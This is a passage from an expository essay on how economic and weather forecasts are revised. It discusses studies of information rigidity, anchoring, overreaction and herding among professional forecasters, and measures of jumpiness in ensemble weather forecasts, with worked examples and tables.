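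They found nearly the same slope when they pooled forecasts of five economic variables for twelve industrialised countries. The published version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), also reports information rigidity in American and international surveys.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), tracked the average forecast error after particular shocks to oil prices, technology and monetary policy, instead of using forecast revisions. Inflation forecasts stayed too low after inflationary shocks, and half of the error took between six months and a year to disappear. With $L$ at 0.55, that would take about three and a half months, so these results suggest slower adjustment than the later ones. Surprisingly, professional forecasters caught up no faster than ordinary consumers.

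### How many separate tests are there?

These studies contain much less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues studied, 40 happened in 2009. Counting these as 40 separate failures would be wrong, because forecasters in the 40 countries all failed to foresee the same financial crisis.

A single month of forecasts can change an estimate. For forecasts made 13 months before the end of the target year in advanced economies, Dovern and colleagues put $L$ at 0.94. They left out the forecasts for 2009 made in December 2008, soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Including those forecasts raises the estimate above 1, which is impossible for a share of forecasters. This happens because forecasters cut their numbers by more between September and December than between June and September, as one would expect in a worsening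 crisis.

The American inflation sample has a related weakness. It covers about 40 years, but its largest movements come from one long rise in inflation and one long fall. If a central bank becomes stricter and long-run inflation drops from 4 to 2 per cent, forecasters can't be sure at first that the change will last, so they lower their forecasts over several years. A researcher later finds a string of downward revisions, each followed by inflation below the forecast, and estimates a positive slope, yet every forecast may have been the best one possible at the time. Across many such episodes, including some in which the bank relented and inflation came back, the average slope would be zero. With only one or two episodes, the slope can differ from zero by chance, and the usual standard errors don't reflect this.

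The delay also seems to change over time. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that rigidity fell through the 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983–84 and then rose steadily as the economy became calmer, which would make sense if people pay more attention when more is happening. They also found that rigidity drops a few quarters into an American recession. Their best evidence comes from the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which forecasters in the United States and elsewhere made large revisions with little sign of delay. Everybody could see that shock at the time, so selecting it avoids the problem with choosing recession years, but it is only one episode. The slope of 1.23 is best read as an average over quiet and turbulent periods, and it may not apply to either.

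None of the estimates above uses data from after 2014, so they don't directly show how forecasters responded to the inflation surge that followed the pandemic. The attention argument suggests that forecasters should have caught up quickly with such a visible shock, but Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's finding that people underreact to strong signals suggests that they should have been slow. Adding the surge to the regressions wouldn't be enough to settle this, because inflation rose in most countries at about the same time, and the hundreds of extra forecasts would cover little more than one event.

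### Could anyone have used the pattern?

A reader who knows the slope can easily improve a forecast. If the slope is 1.23 and the average forecast rises from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, the reader multiplies the revision of 0.4 by 1.23 and adds the result to 2.4, which gives about 2.9 per cent.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than the slope suggests, because most of a forecast's error comes from news that hasn't arrived yet. If two more pieces of news are still to come, the slow forecaster who holds back 40 per cent of each piece has an error variance of 0.16 from the news she held back and 2 from the news to come. The best possible correction based on her latest revision removes 0.11 of this 2.16, or about 5 per cent. For real forecasts, Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by Christopher Crowe that adjusting the consensus in this way would also have reduced its mean squared error by about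 5 per cent between 2007 and 2009.

The forecasters often couldn't have made the correction themselves. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters don't see the average when they submit their forecasts, though those who answer Consensus Economics probably know what their competitors said a month earlier. Anyone who uses either survey can adjust the average once it is published.

A reader correcting forecasts at the time would also have needed to know the slope, which Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated from data that run to 2010. In 1980, that reader would have had only about ten years of data, from an unusually turbulent decade. Croushore (2025) makes a similar criticism of tests of whether growth forecasts take proper account of monetary policy. Most of those tests used the whole sample at once, and final figures that nobody had when the forecasts were made. He argues for using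 real-time data and testing each correction on later years.

Correcting a forecast with exactly twice the true slope brings no improvement on average, and using a larger slope makes the forecast worse. Applying a slope of 1.23 would therefore have made forecasts worse on average if the true slope was below about 0.6, which is well within the range consistent with 40 years of American data.

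## Is slow revision caused by anchoring or by something else?

Nearly all the slow forecasts in the previous section were averages across forecasters. When researchers run the error-on-revision regression on individual forecasters, the slope is negative more often than positive, so after a forecaster raises her forecast, the outcome tends to fall below it. This is hard to explain by anchoring, because if people stayed too close to their last forecast, their individual revisions would be too small, not just the average.

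### Slow averages and hasty individuals

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression at both levels on 22 series of American forecasts, the longest of which run from 1968 to 2016. They come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members are anonymous, and from Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 financial institutions that names them. The forecasts are for three quarters ahead. The table shows seven of the series, all from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with standard errors in brackets.

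| Forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.07) |
| Inflation, GDP price index | 1.41 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.13) |
| Inflation, consumer prices | 0.29 (0.22) | −0.19 (0.12) |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 (0.23) | −0.59 (0.07) |
| Unemployment | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.12) |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.10) |
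| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 (0.27) | −0.19 (0.10) |

The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and the slope for individual forecasters was negative in 14. Several of the series are interest rates that move together, so the 22 results aren't independent.

A reader who wants to correct a forecast therefore needs to know whether it is an average or one forecaster's. If the average forecast of nominal GDP growth rises from 4 to 5 per cent, the slope of 0.56 suggests an outcome of about 5.6 per cent. If one forecaster makes the same change, the slope of −0.22 suggests about 4.8 per cent.

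The individual slopes in the table pool all forecasters, which can hide overreaction. A forecaster who is always too optimistic about growth repeatedly cuts her forecast, but it is still too high after each cut. Because her downward revisions coincide with outcomes below her forecasts, she appears to revise too slowly. When Bordalo and colleagues estimated a separate slope for each forecaster, the median for the GDP price index was −0.11, compared with 0.18 in the pooled data. The median slope was significantly negative for 13 of the 22 series.

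### How a panel can do both

Suppose that inflation will be either 1 or 3 per cent, with equal probability, so everybody starts with a forecast of 2. Each forecaster then sees a private signal that is either one point too high or one point too low, again with equal probability. The true value and the error in the signal have the same variance, so the best forecast is halfway between 2 and the signal. A forecaster who sees 4 should forecast 3, because only inflation of 3 could have produced that signal. A forecaster who sees 2 has learned nothing and should keep her forecast at 2.

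Suppose instead that all the forecasters start at 2 per cent and move 70 per cent of the way towards the figure they see, in a year when inflation will be 3 per cent. Half of them see 4 per cent and raise their forecasts to 3.4 per cent. The other half see 2 per cent and leave their forecasts unchanged.

- The forecasters who revised went up by 1.4 points and ended 0.4 too high. Their slope is −0.4/1.4, or about −0.29.
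- The average went up by 0.7 points, to 2.7, and ended 0.3 too low. Its slope is 0.3/0.7, or about +0.43.

The slopes are the same in a year when inflation is 1, because the revisions and errors both change sign. The forecasters who stayed at 2 are a point too low in some years and a point too high in others, so they don't affect the individual slope.

The average lags because half of the panel saw nothing useful and nobody could see anyone else's signal. For a general weight $w$ on the signal, the slopes are

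$$\text{average: } \frac{1-w}{w}, \qquad \text{individual: } \frac{1}{2w} - 1.$$

At any weight between 0.5 and 1, individuals overreact and their average still adjusts too slowly. With the correct weight of 0.5, the individual slope is zero and the slope for the average is 1. This is the case Coibion and Gorodnichenko described, in which forecasters are rational but have noisy signals. In this example, overreaction makes each forecaster less accurate but brings the average closer to the truth, from 0.5 points too low to 0.3 points too low.

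Bordalo and colleagues explain the excess with a model called diagnostic expectations. In this model, people exaggerate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely, even if it remains improbable. As a result, they respond $1+\theta$ times as strongly as they should. Estimates of $\theta$ average about 0.5, and in the example above it is 0.4. People who are overconfident about their private information would behave similarly. But neither account explains why individual forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates underreact.

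The average forecast should lag less when forecasters have more information in common. This may be why the average forecast of the ten-year Treasury rate showed no lag. Everyone can see the current yield, which already reflects what many traders expect.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists the sign of each slope when one cause acts alone.

| Cause | Average | Individual | What else should appear |
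| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring on one's own last forecast | + | + | New forecasts too close to the forecaster's old ones |
| Anchoring on the last published figure | + or − | + or − | Outcomes further from the last figure than the forecasts were |
| Late information | + | 0 | Many unchanged forecasts, and full adjustment by those who revise |
| Noisy private information | + | 0 | Revisions by nearly everyone, with lasting disagreement |
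| Overreaction to private information | + if signals are noisy enough | − | Stronger opinions than the evidence supports |
| A wish to stay near the crowd | + | + | Published forecasts that differ less than private beliefs |
| A wish to stand out | + if signals are noisy enough | − | A weaker effect in anonymous surveys |
| A fixed cost of revising | + | 0 | Long pauses followed by large changes |
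| Reporting noise | 0 | − | Mistakes in one number that don't affect the others |

Most of the possible causes make the average forecast slow to change, so we can't identify the cause from the evidence in the previous section. Individual forecasters' slopes narrow the possibilities, but each sign is consistent with several causes.

Anchoring on the last published figure can appear in the regression as either underreaction or overreaction, because the figure itself moves. If a one-off jump in petrol prices raises last month's inflation, a forecaster anchored on that figure will raise her forecast for next month by too much. The regression then shows overreaction, even though she is staying too close to a reference value.

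### Could reporting noise explain the negative slopes?

As the previous section showed, random errors make the slope negative even if a forecaster's judgement is perfect. For instance, typing 2.9 instead of 2.4 raises her revision by half a point and lowers her forecast error by the same amount.

If every report contains its own independent slip, the slips' share of the variance of a forecaster's revisions is twice the size of the slope. For consumer prices, where the slope is −0.19, slips would have to make up 38 per cent of that variance. Revisions to the average forecast had a standard deviation of 0.47 points, and individual revisions vary at least as much, so the slips would need a standard deviation of at least 0.2 points. Typing and rounding errors are probably smaller than that. When Yetman compared answers that should have agreed in the same survey, the average gap was under 0.1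 points, though a few large mistakes can add a lot to a variance.

Bordalo and colleagues also regressed the forecast error for one quarter on the forecast revision for a different quarter. A typing mistake in one quarter's forecast wouldn't affect the other's, but the slopes were still clearly negative.

This check doesn't remove noise that affects the whole forecast. An economist might be unusually gloomy on the day she fills in the form, or her spreadsheet might contain a mistake that feeds into every quarter. These errors are unrelated to the outcome and will probably be gone next time, so they produce negative slopes at every horizon, just as overreaction to real news does.

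### Do forecasters anchor on the last published figure?

Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, published in a journal in 2009, proposed a more specific test. They used average forecasts of ten monthly American statistics, including retail sales and consumer confidence, from a survey that financial markets followed closely. They suppose that the forecast $F$ is a weighted average of the best forecast $E$ and the last published figure $A$:

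$$F = \lambda E + (1-\lambda)A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E - F = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,(F - A).$$

For example, suppose retail sales didn't grow last month and the evidence points to growth of 1.0 per cent this month. A forecaster who gives last month's figure a fifth of the weight will predict 0.8 per cent. Her forecast is 0.2 points too low and 0.8 points above the anchor, so the ratio of the shortfall to the distance from the anchor is 0.25.

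Campbell and Sharpe found exactly this ratio for retail sales. For consumer confidence it was 0.71, which implies that the old figure gets about 40 per cent of the weight. They put the typical weight on the old figure at about 30 per cent. The ratio was significantly positive for eight of the ten statistics, with either last month's figure or a three-month average as the anchor. The gap between forecast and anchor explained a quarter of the variance in retail sales forecast errors.

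If only the gap between the forecast and the anchor matters, raising both by the same amount should not change the expected error, so their coefficients should be equal and opposite. When Campbell and Sharpe estimated the coefficients separately for consumer confidence, they got 0.76 and −0.74. The prediction failed clearly only for inflation excluding food and energy, where the average forecast varied little and was 0.2 per cent in 117 of 176 months.

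Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, argue that this bias is a statistical artefact. They find that adjusting forecasts for the estimated bias doesn't make them more accurate, and that the test gives misleading results when analysts use more information than it assumes.

Using averages creates another difficulty, because the average forecast can look anchored when no individual forecaster is. In the panel with private signals, if the last published figure was 2 and everyone uses the correct weight of 0.5, the average forecast in a year with inflation of 3 is 2.5. This is half a point above the last figure and half a point too low, so the test would indicate that forecasters give the old figure half of the weight.

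Retail sales and durable goods orders are better evidence of anchoring because strong months tended to be followed by weak ones, so the best forecast after a strong month is low. Private information alone would keep the average forecast too close to that low number, not to last month's high one. But forecasters may have underestimated how often strong months reverse, which would be a statistical mistake rather than anchoring.

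Campbell and Sharpe then measured how Treasury yields changed from five minutes before each release to ten minutes after. If traders had taken the average forecast at face value, yields would have responded to the whole surprise. Yields responded strongly to the unpredictable part and hardly at all to the part that the anchoring equation predicted. This suggests that the bias was real and that traders allowed for it, which is hard to reconcile with Hess and Orbe's finding. But it doesn't show that anchoring caused the bias. Bond prices combine many traders' information, so they could reflect information missing from a survey average even if no one in the survey was anchored.

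### Forecasts that lean towards a target

A central bank's inflation target is another possible anchor. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (Seong and Lee, 2025) examines half-yearly forecasts from 1999 to 2024. The target was 3 per cent until 2015 and has been 2 per cent since. The bank's inflation forecasts one and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below the target at the time of the forecast, and too low when it was above. Forecasts of growth and unemployment showed no similar bias. Seong and Lee also cite a study that found the same pattern at the European Central Bank.

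Simple corrections based on the bank's past errors generally made the Korean forecasts more accurate, so someone could have used this pattern. But 26 years contain only 52 half-years, and inflation tends to stay on one side of a target for several half-years at a time, so there were far fewer than 52 separate episodes.

The bank had good reason to expect some return to the target, because it sets interest rates to bring that about, but it expected too much. It may have anchored on the target or overestimated its own influence. It may also have been reluctant to publish a forecast that it would miss the target, since households and firms might then have expected the same.

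### Do forecasters anchor on their own last number?

In *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bordalo and colleagues, partly from the same survey. He studied individual answers to the American and European surveys of professional forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, and found in all three that people underreact to news because they tie each revision to their own previous forecast. That forecast mattered much more than the latest published data.

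Fuhrer considers the slope from regressing forecast errors on revisions a weak test of overreaction. *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement* (Clements, 2022) attributes this objection to Fuhrer's finding that the level of the new forecast predicts the error, but the change from the old one doesn't. A forecaster whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low may always have exaggerated, without overreacting to the latest news.

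Rational forecasters with private signals would also produce the pattern Fuhrer found. As Bordalo and colleagues describe it, forecasters above the average tend to revise down and those below it tend to revise up. In the example with the correct weight of 0.5 and inflation of 3, half of the panel forecasts 3, the other half forecasts 2, and the average is 2.5. Once the survey publishes the average, everyone can work out that inflation will be 3. The forecasters below the average revise up by a point and the others don't revise. In a year with inflation of 1, the forecasters above the average revise down by a point. Each forecaster's distance from the average therefore predicts her next revision, even though every forecast was the best one possible at the time.

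When Bordalo and colleagues added the distance from the previous consensus to their regression, the slope on revisions stayed negative and often became more negative. The tendency to move towards the average therefore doesn't explain the signs of overreaction, though the result doesn't rule out some anchoring as well.

Clements took the 50 people who had answered the Survey of Professional Forecasters most often between 1990 and 2017 and corrected each person's forecasts using only that person's earlier record. Some forecasters had been persistently more accurate than others, but the evidence for persistent differences was considerably weaker after the correction. The inefficiencies he corrected are therefore large enough to matter in practice. Clements doesn't try to settle the dispute, though, and the correction would help a forecaster who exaggerates as well as one whose numbers are merely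 noisy.

### Reputation and the crowd

A forecaster may know the best forecast and publish something else. A large revision can look like an admission that her last forecast was bad, and being wrong alone may harm her more than being wrong with everybody else. Both worries would make her revise her published forecasts too slowly. A forecaster who wants to win a contest has the opposite motive, because she gains little from being right when everybody else is too.

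According to *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates* (Giacomini, Skreta and Turén, 2018), Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) ruled out herding among professional forecasters. Later studies found it among forecasters at banks and industrial companies, and among the young and inexperienced.

Giacomini and colleagues studied a Bloomberg survey in which about 75 forecasters predicted annual American inflation. Herding would have been easy, because the forecasters could see one another's numbers, and the average, at any time. But a model in which they copied the average fitted the data worse than one in which they responded to published inflation figures. In particular, the copying model predicted less disagreement than there was.

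But Baley and Turén used the same survey, mostly for later years, and found that forecasters were more likely to revise when they were far from the average forecast, and that their new forecasts were closer to it. They point out that this could reflect either concern for reputation or shared information. An economist who sees that 70 colleagues disagree with her has new information, so moving towards their view can improve her forecast.

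Bordalo and colleagues give two arguments against reputation as the main cause. A forecaster who dislikes large revisions should also hold back on the current quarter, but the slopes for that quarter were still mostly negative. And if forecasters exaggerated to stand out, the effect should be stronger when the survey publishes their names, but for the ten-year Treasury rate, the individual slope was −0.19 in the anonymous survey and −0.18 in the named one.

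The comparison of surveys is weaker than it looks, because a bank's economist may send the anonymous survey the same forecast she already published for clients. Anonymity would then have no effect on her forecast.

### Why leave a forecast unchanged?

The explanation that forecasters receive information late is easier to check, because forecasters without new information would leave their forecasts unchanged. About 55 per cent of them would have to repeat their old numbers each quarter to produce Coibion and Gorodnichenko's slope of 1.23 for inflation. In Bordalo and colleagues' data for the GDP price index, only about 5 per cent did, so late information can't explain much of the lag in that survey.

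The Bloomberg survey is different, perhaps because its forecasters don't have to fill in a new form each quarter. Baley and Turén found that they changed their inflation forecasts in about 43 per cent of months between 2010 and 2019, by about a quarter of a percentage point at a time. The forecasters also revised less often as the end of the year approached, even though a new inflation figure came out every month.

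Giacomini and colleagues found that forecasters who had revised in a given month were more accurate than those who hadn't. A standard test rejected efficiency for the revisers' average forecast at 3 of 18 forecast distances, compared with 10 of 18 for the others. Each distance had only eight years of data, so the exact counts don't mean much, but the contrast is what we would expect if forecasters update late.

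Forecasters who leave their forecasts unchanged may still be following the news. They may think a small change is not worth the trouble, or may want to look steady. Baley and Turén model this as a fixed cost of revising. If this cost were the only cause, a forecast should become more likely to change the longer it has stood, because unused news piles up. In the data, the chance of a revision was about 50 per cent for a new forecast and below 30 per cent for one that had stood for six months. Some forecasters may be less attentive than others, so that the oldest forecasts belong to people who rarely revise. The oldest forecasts also occur late in the year, when a new monthly figure changes the annual total less.

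A fixed cost of revising can also complicate the evidence for overreaction. Baley and Turén repeated a test, based on work by Broer and Kohlhas (2022) and Gemmi and Valchev (2023), that adds the forecaster's distance from the consensus to the error-on-revision regression. The slope on revisions was negative, and the outcome tended to fall on the same side of the forecast as the consensus. Baley and Turén got the same signs from simulated forecasters who process every fact correctly, face a fixed cost of revising and prefer to stay near the consensus. A negative individual slope therefore doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the news, although the usual interpretation of these results is that people give too much weight to private information and too little to public information.

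### Small surprises and enormous ones

All of these tests fit the same straight line to small and large revisions. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022) tested this assumption in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, using 63,601 forecasts of companies' sales growth, each an average across the analysts who follow the company. Analysts had moved too little when their revisions were of ordinary size, but too far when the revisions were very large, whether up or down.

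One explanation is that analysts apply the same simple rule to every surprise. Suppose an analyst always carries half of a sales surprise into next year's forecast. After a surprise of 4 points, 3 of which will last, she raises the forecast by 2 points, which is 1 too few. After a surprise of 40 points from one huge contract, only 4 of which will last, she raises it by 20, which is 16 too many. The rule may still work well on average.

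This pattern counts against a constant pull towards the old forecast, which would make analysts adjust too slowly whatever the size of the revision. Private information alone can't explain it either, because averaging rational people's forecasts can make the average too slow, as in the example above, but can't make it overreact. The slowness after ordinary revisions is less informative, because the data are averages and private information could explain it.

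Laboratory evidence helps because the experimenter chooses the signals and so knows the correct update. In Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's experiment, people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. This can be consistent with the seemingly opposite result for sales, because a strong signal in the experiment is an informative one, and an enormous jump in sales may be weak evidence about next year. Treating it like any other surprise is then an overreaction to weak evidence. The experiment shows that people can misjudge news in both directions, but not how much of the slowness in professional surveys has the same cause.

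### Can anchoring be ruled out?

Anchoring on one's own last forecast would make the individual slopes positive. In most of these series they aren't, so anchoring can't be the only cause. It remains a good candidate for the series with positive slopes, such as unemployment and short-term interest rates. But those rates fell for most of the period, and forecasts of them were about half a point too high on average. Forecasters who were learning about a long decline could have produced the same slopes without anchoring.

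Even the negative slopes leave room for anchoring if the forecasts are also noisy. Take the slow forecaster from the previous section, who uses 60 per cent of each piece of news at once and the rest one forecast later. Suppose that a whole panel behaves like this and sees exactly the same news, and that each person also adds a random error with half the variance of the news. The errors cancel in the average, which has a slope of 0.24/0.52, or +0.46. The individual slope is

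$$\frac{0.24 - 0.5}{0.52 + 1} \approx -0.17.$$

These slopes are close to the 0.56 and −0.22 that Bordalo and colleagues found for nominal GDP. Here all forecasters react too little to the news, and none has private information. The slopes have the same signs in the 70 per cent example, where forecasters react too strongly to their private signals.

The check across different quarters rules out errors in single numbers, so the noise would have to come from judgements that affect the whole forecast. Researchers could measure it by asking the same forecasters again a few days later, when little has happened, and seeing how much their answers change.

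Anchoring and reputation are even harder to separate using published forecasts. An economist who believes inflation will be 3 per cent but publishes 2.7 to avoid a large revision leaves the same record as one who believes it will be 2.7 because she is anchored to her earlier forecast. To tell them apart, a researcher would need evidence of what each believed, such as how she invested her own money.

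## Does a trend or a jump in successive weather forecasts tell us anything about the weather?

Suppose that a weather model predicts a maximum of 12°C for Saturday when it is run on Monday, 10°C on Tuesday and 8°C on Wednesday. A forecaster might conclude that Saturday will be colder than 8°C. If all three runs had predicted 8°C, she might conclude that the forecast is unusually safe. The first conclusion assumes that a trend across runs will continue, and the second assumes that agreement between runs is a sign of accuracy.

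If the forecasts are efficient, the next revision should average zero whatever the earlier revisions were, so we shouldn't expect a trend to continue. Agreement between successive runs could still suggest that the forecast is more reliable, because the runs might agree more in weeks when the weather is easy to predict.

Weather models are useful for testing both beliefs. Economists' forecasts may reflect concern for reputation, which is hard to separate from anchoring, but a model's forecasts can't. Researchers can also rerun one version of a model over decades of past weather.

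### A fresh start every few hours

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how it will change. Global forecasting centres typically start a new run every 6 to 12 hours, using the observations that have arrived since the last one (Richardson, 2024, *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*).

The starting estimate is never exact, and small differences in it grow roughly exponentially at first. A difference of 0.1 degrees that doubled every two days would reach 0.8 degrees after six days and 3.2 after ten. Eventually two runs are no more alike than two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. Runs that start 12 hours apart can therefore give very different forecasts for next weekend. The later run is better on average but sometimes much worse. Richardson cites an estimate that making the starting estimate ten times more accurate would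 extend the range of useful daily forecasts by up to five days.

To show this uncertainty, centres run a set of forecasts called an ensemble, typically with 20 to 50 members. One member, the control, starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere, and the others start from slightly altered versions of it. The average of the members is the ensemble mean, and their typical distance from it is the spread. Averaged over many cases, the spread in a well-tuned system equals the error of the ensemble mean. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run ensembles regularly since December 1992.

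### Do trends continue?

Forecasters call the first belief d(prog)/dt, the rate of change of the prognosis. This belief is hard to test because centres keep changing their models, and a rule that worked for one version may fail for the next. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, avoided this problem by using a frozen model, a single version of an American model that produced forecasts for 23 years of past weather. He examined temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above sea level at selected locations on 2,070 days, all between January and March.

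Extrapolating the trend had little value. Hamill also tested the second belief and found that disagreement between recent runs revealed little about the accuracy of the latest one. The long record makes this good evidence, but it covers only one model, one season and one kind of temperature.

Fowler, Jensen and colleagues apply economists' tests to weather forecasts in *Measuring the quality of updating high resolution time-lagged ensemble probability forecasts*. They use the correlation between successive revisions and the Wald–Wolfowitz runs test, which uses only the signs of the revisions. A run is an unbroken string of revisions in the same direction, so + + + + + − − − − + + contains three runs. If seven rises and four falls came in random order, there would be about six runs on average, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 3 per cent. Too few runs suggest that revisions tend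 to continue in the same direction. The test ignores the size of the revisions, which prevents one enormous change from dominating the result but also discards information.

Fowler and colleagues tried both tests on hourly forecasts of heavy snow in the United States in January 2016. They measured how the size of several areas where snow was possible changed from one forecast to the next. The revisions for one area formed only two runs, which had a probability of 3.6 per cent if the order was random. The correlation between successive revisions for that area was 0.30, but with so few forecasts it was not statistically significant. Another area's revisions were larger and formed six runs, which is consistent with random order.

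An earlier trial of the same tests covered temperature, pressure and wind speed in Boston, Chicago, Denver and Los Angeles. Each of the 12 series had 14 forecasts, made six hours apart. Only the Los Angeles wind forecasts had a significant correlation between successive revisions, and it was negative, so these forecasts zigzagged. But even if all 12 series were efficient and independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent level would be 46 per cent.

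The trial could also have missed real patterns in the revisions. Fourteen forecasts give only 13 revisions, so the correlation has a standard error of about 0.28 and must exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant. A slow forecaster whose revisions had a correlation of 0.46 would usually go undetected. Both tests also allow for a steady drift. Pressure forecasts for Boston and Chicago drifted over the three and a half days, but their revisions showed no significant pattern.

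Fowler and colleagues think large revisions in a consistent direction usually mean that a forecast is responding properly to new information, and they look for revisions that are both large and random. An economist would be more suspicious of the consistent revisions, because they suggest that the forecaster left information out of earlier forecasts. We can't tell which interpretation is right from the order of the revisions alone, because it also matters whether they bring the forecast closer to the outcome.

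### Measuring jumpiness

Meteorologists call large or alternating changes between successive forecasts "jumpiness". In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson measure the average difference between two successive weather maps over a region and divide it by the typical variation within the maps. Otherwise, a model with smoother maps would look more consistent just because its numbers vary less.

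In this study, a change counts as a jump if it is more than half the usual size for forecasts that far ahead. One jump is a flip, two consecutive jumps in opposite directions are a flip-flop, and three alternating jumps are a flip-flop-flip.

Richardson describes the flip-flop index that Griffiths and colleagues introduced in 2019, which doesn't need a threshold. It adds up the sizes of all the changes between successive forecasts and subtracts the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts. A series that only rises or only falls scores zero.

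These measures follow a single number or map at a time. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, compare whole ensembles. If the members of one ensemble are $f_i$ and those of the next are $g_j$, the divergence between them is

$$d(f,g) = \operatorname{mean}|f_i-g_j| - \tfrac12\operatorname{mean}|f_i-f_j| - \tfrac12\operatorname{mean}|g_i-g_j|,$$

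where each mean covers all possible pairs, including each member paired with itself. The first term measures how far apart the two ensembles are, and the other two subtract the disagreement within each.

Suppose one ensemble has two members, which put a storm 0 and 100 km to the right of some line, and the next ensemble puts it at 100 and 200 km. The mean moves by 100 km. The divergence is the average distance between the ensembles minus half the average distance within each, which is 100 − 25 − 25, or 50 km. If both members had been at 50 km and then both at 150 km, the mean would have moved just as far, but the divergence would have been 100 km. The same shift produces a larger divergence when the earlier ensemble had less spread.

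Richardson and colleagues average the divergence over all successive pairs of forecasts. A steady trend can make this average large, so they also calculate a divergence index, which is the average minus $1/(L-1)$ times the divergence between the first and last of $L$ forecasts. The next table compares two storms. For simplicity, it uses single forecasts, so the divergence is just the distance between them.

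| | Steady trend | Flip-flops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast positions, km | 200, 150, 100, 50 | 100, 50, 100, 50 |
| Revisions, km | −50, −50, −50 | −50, +50, −50 |
| Flip-flop index | 0 | 100 |
| Mean divergence | 50 | 50 |
| Divergence index | 0 | 33 |

*Evaluation of the Consistency of ECMWF Ensemble Forecasts*, which introduced this approach, reports that the largest jumps in forecasts of Atlantic and European weather patterns tended to come 7 to 9 days before the date being forecast. The most informative revisions to Melbourne's temperature forecasts came about as far ahead. According to the paper, an apparent flip-flop in a single index can also hide a more complex change.

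### Do steady forecasts have smaller errors?

Zsótér and colleagues began their study after ECMWF's forecasts for 23 February 2008 switched back and forth. The forecasts first showed a ridge of high pressure over Britain. The next run, 12 hours later, showed a much more direct westerly flow instead, and the run after that showed the ridge again. The ensemble mean also jumped, but by less than the control forecast.

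They then examined about two and a half years of forecasts from ECMWF and the British Met Office. The ensemble mean made about as many single jumps as the control but fewer flip-flops. To test whether jumpiness predicts error, they grouped nine summer months of ECMWF forecasts by the number of consecutive flips, from none to three, and separately by the size of the ensemble's spread. Error depended only weakly on the number of flips, but spread predicted it well.

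The difference makes sense because the last few runs are a small ensemble, and some of them are out of date. Today's ensemble contains dozens of runs that all use the latest observations, so its spread is a better guide to how uncertain the weather is.

Richardson and colleagues tested the same idea on hurricanes. They collected ensemble forecasts from ECMWF, the Met Office and the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) for named Atlantic storms from 2019 to 2021. Each of their 139 cases is a storm at a particular time, with at least six successive forecasts from every centre. They measured how far to the left or right of its actual path each forecast put the storm, because a storm's position in that direction largely determines where it reaches land.

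The first two columns of numbers in the table below give correlations with the error of a single forecast made 72 to 108 hours ahead. The last two give correlations with the average error over all the forecasts for a case.

| Ensemble | Latest jump | Spread | Mean divergence | Divergence index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| Met Office | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
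| NCEP | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.67 | −0.30 |

Spread was nearly always the better guide to forecast error. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in errors, while one of 0.6 accounts for 36 per cent. Richardson and colleagues conclude that jumpiness was not linked to skill, and that users shouldn't treat consistency as a measure of confidence.

The mean divergence seems to contradict this, because its correlations with error are above 0.5, but much of that relationship probably follows from how the two are calculated. If the first forecast is 400 km out and the last is 50 km out, there must have been large revisions in between, and the average error over all the forecasts includes the early misses. When the latest forecast comes out, a large total of past revisions may mean only that the bad forecasts are over. The divergence index, which allows for the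 trend, has no positive correlation with error at any of the three centres.

The 139 cases also provide less evidence than 139 separate storms would, because the same hurricane can count as a new case every 12 hours. The exact correlations matter less than the result's agreement with Hamill's and the European study's.

### Hurricane Laura

Hurricane Laura, which struck Louisiana early on 27 August 2020, was one of the jumpiest cases in the ECMWF forecasts. The earliest forecasts put landfall on the central or eastern Gulf coast. Between 22 and 24 August, successive forecasts alternated between the western and central coast. They then settled on the west.

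The storm's observed position just before landfall was within the range of all these ensembles, including the ones that flip-flopped, except the 48-hour forecast made on 25 August, after the forecasts had settled down. Anyone who judged the forecasts by how well successive runs agreed would have become more confident just before an ensemble failed to include the observed position.

The other two centres' forecasts of Laura didn't flip-flop in the same way. The jumpiest cases at one centre were usually unremarkable at the others, and only one case had an exceptionally high divergence index at more than one centre. If some storms were inherently hard to forecast consistently, or if missing observations had caused the jumps, the same cases should have been jumpy at all three centres. Richardson and colleagues think flaws in the individual models or the limited number of ensemble members are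 more likely causes.

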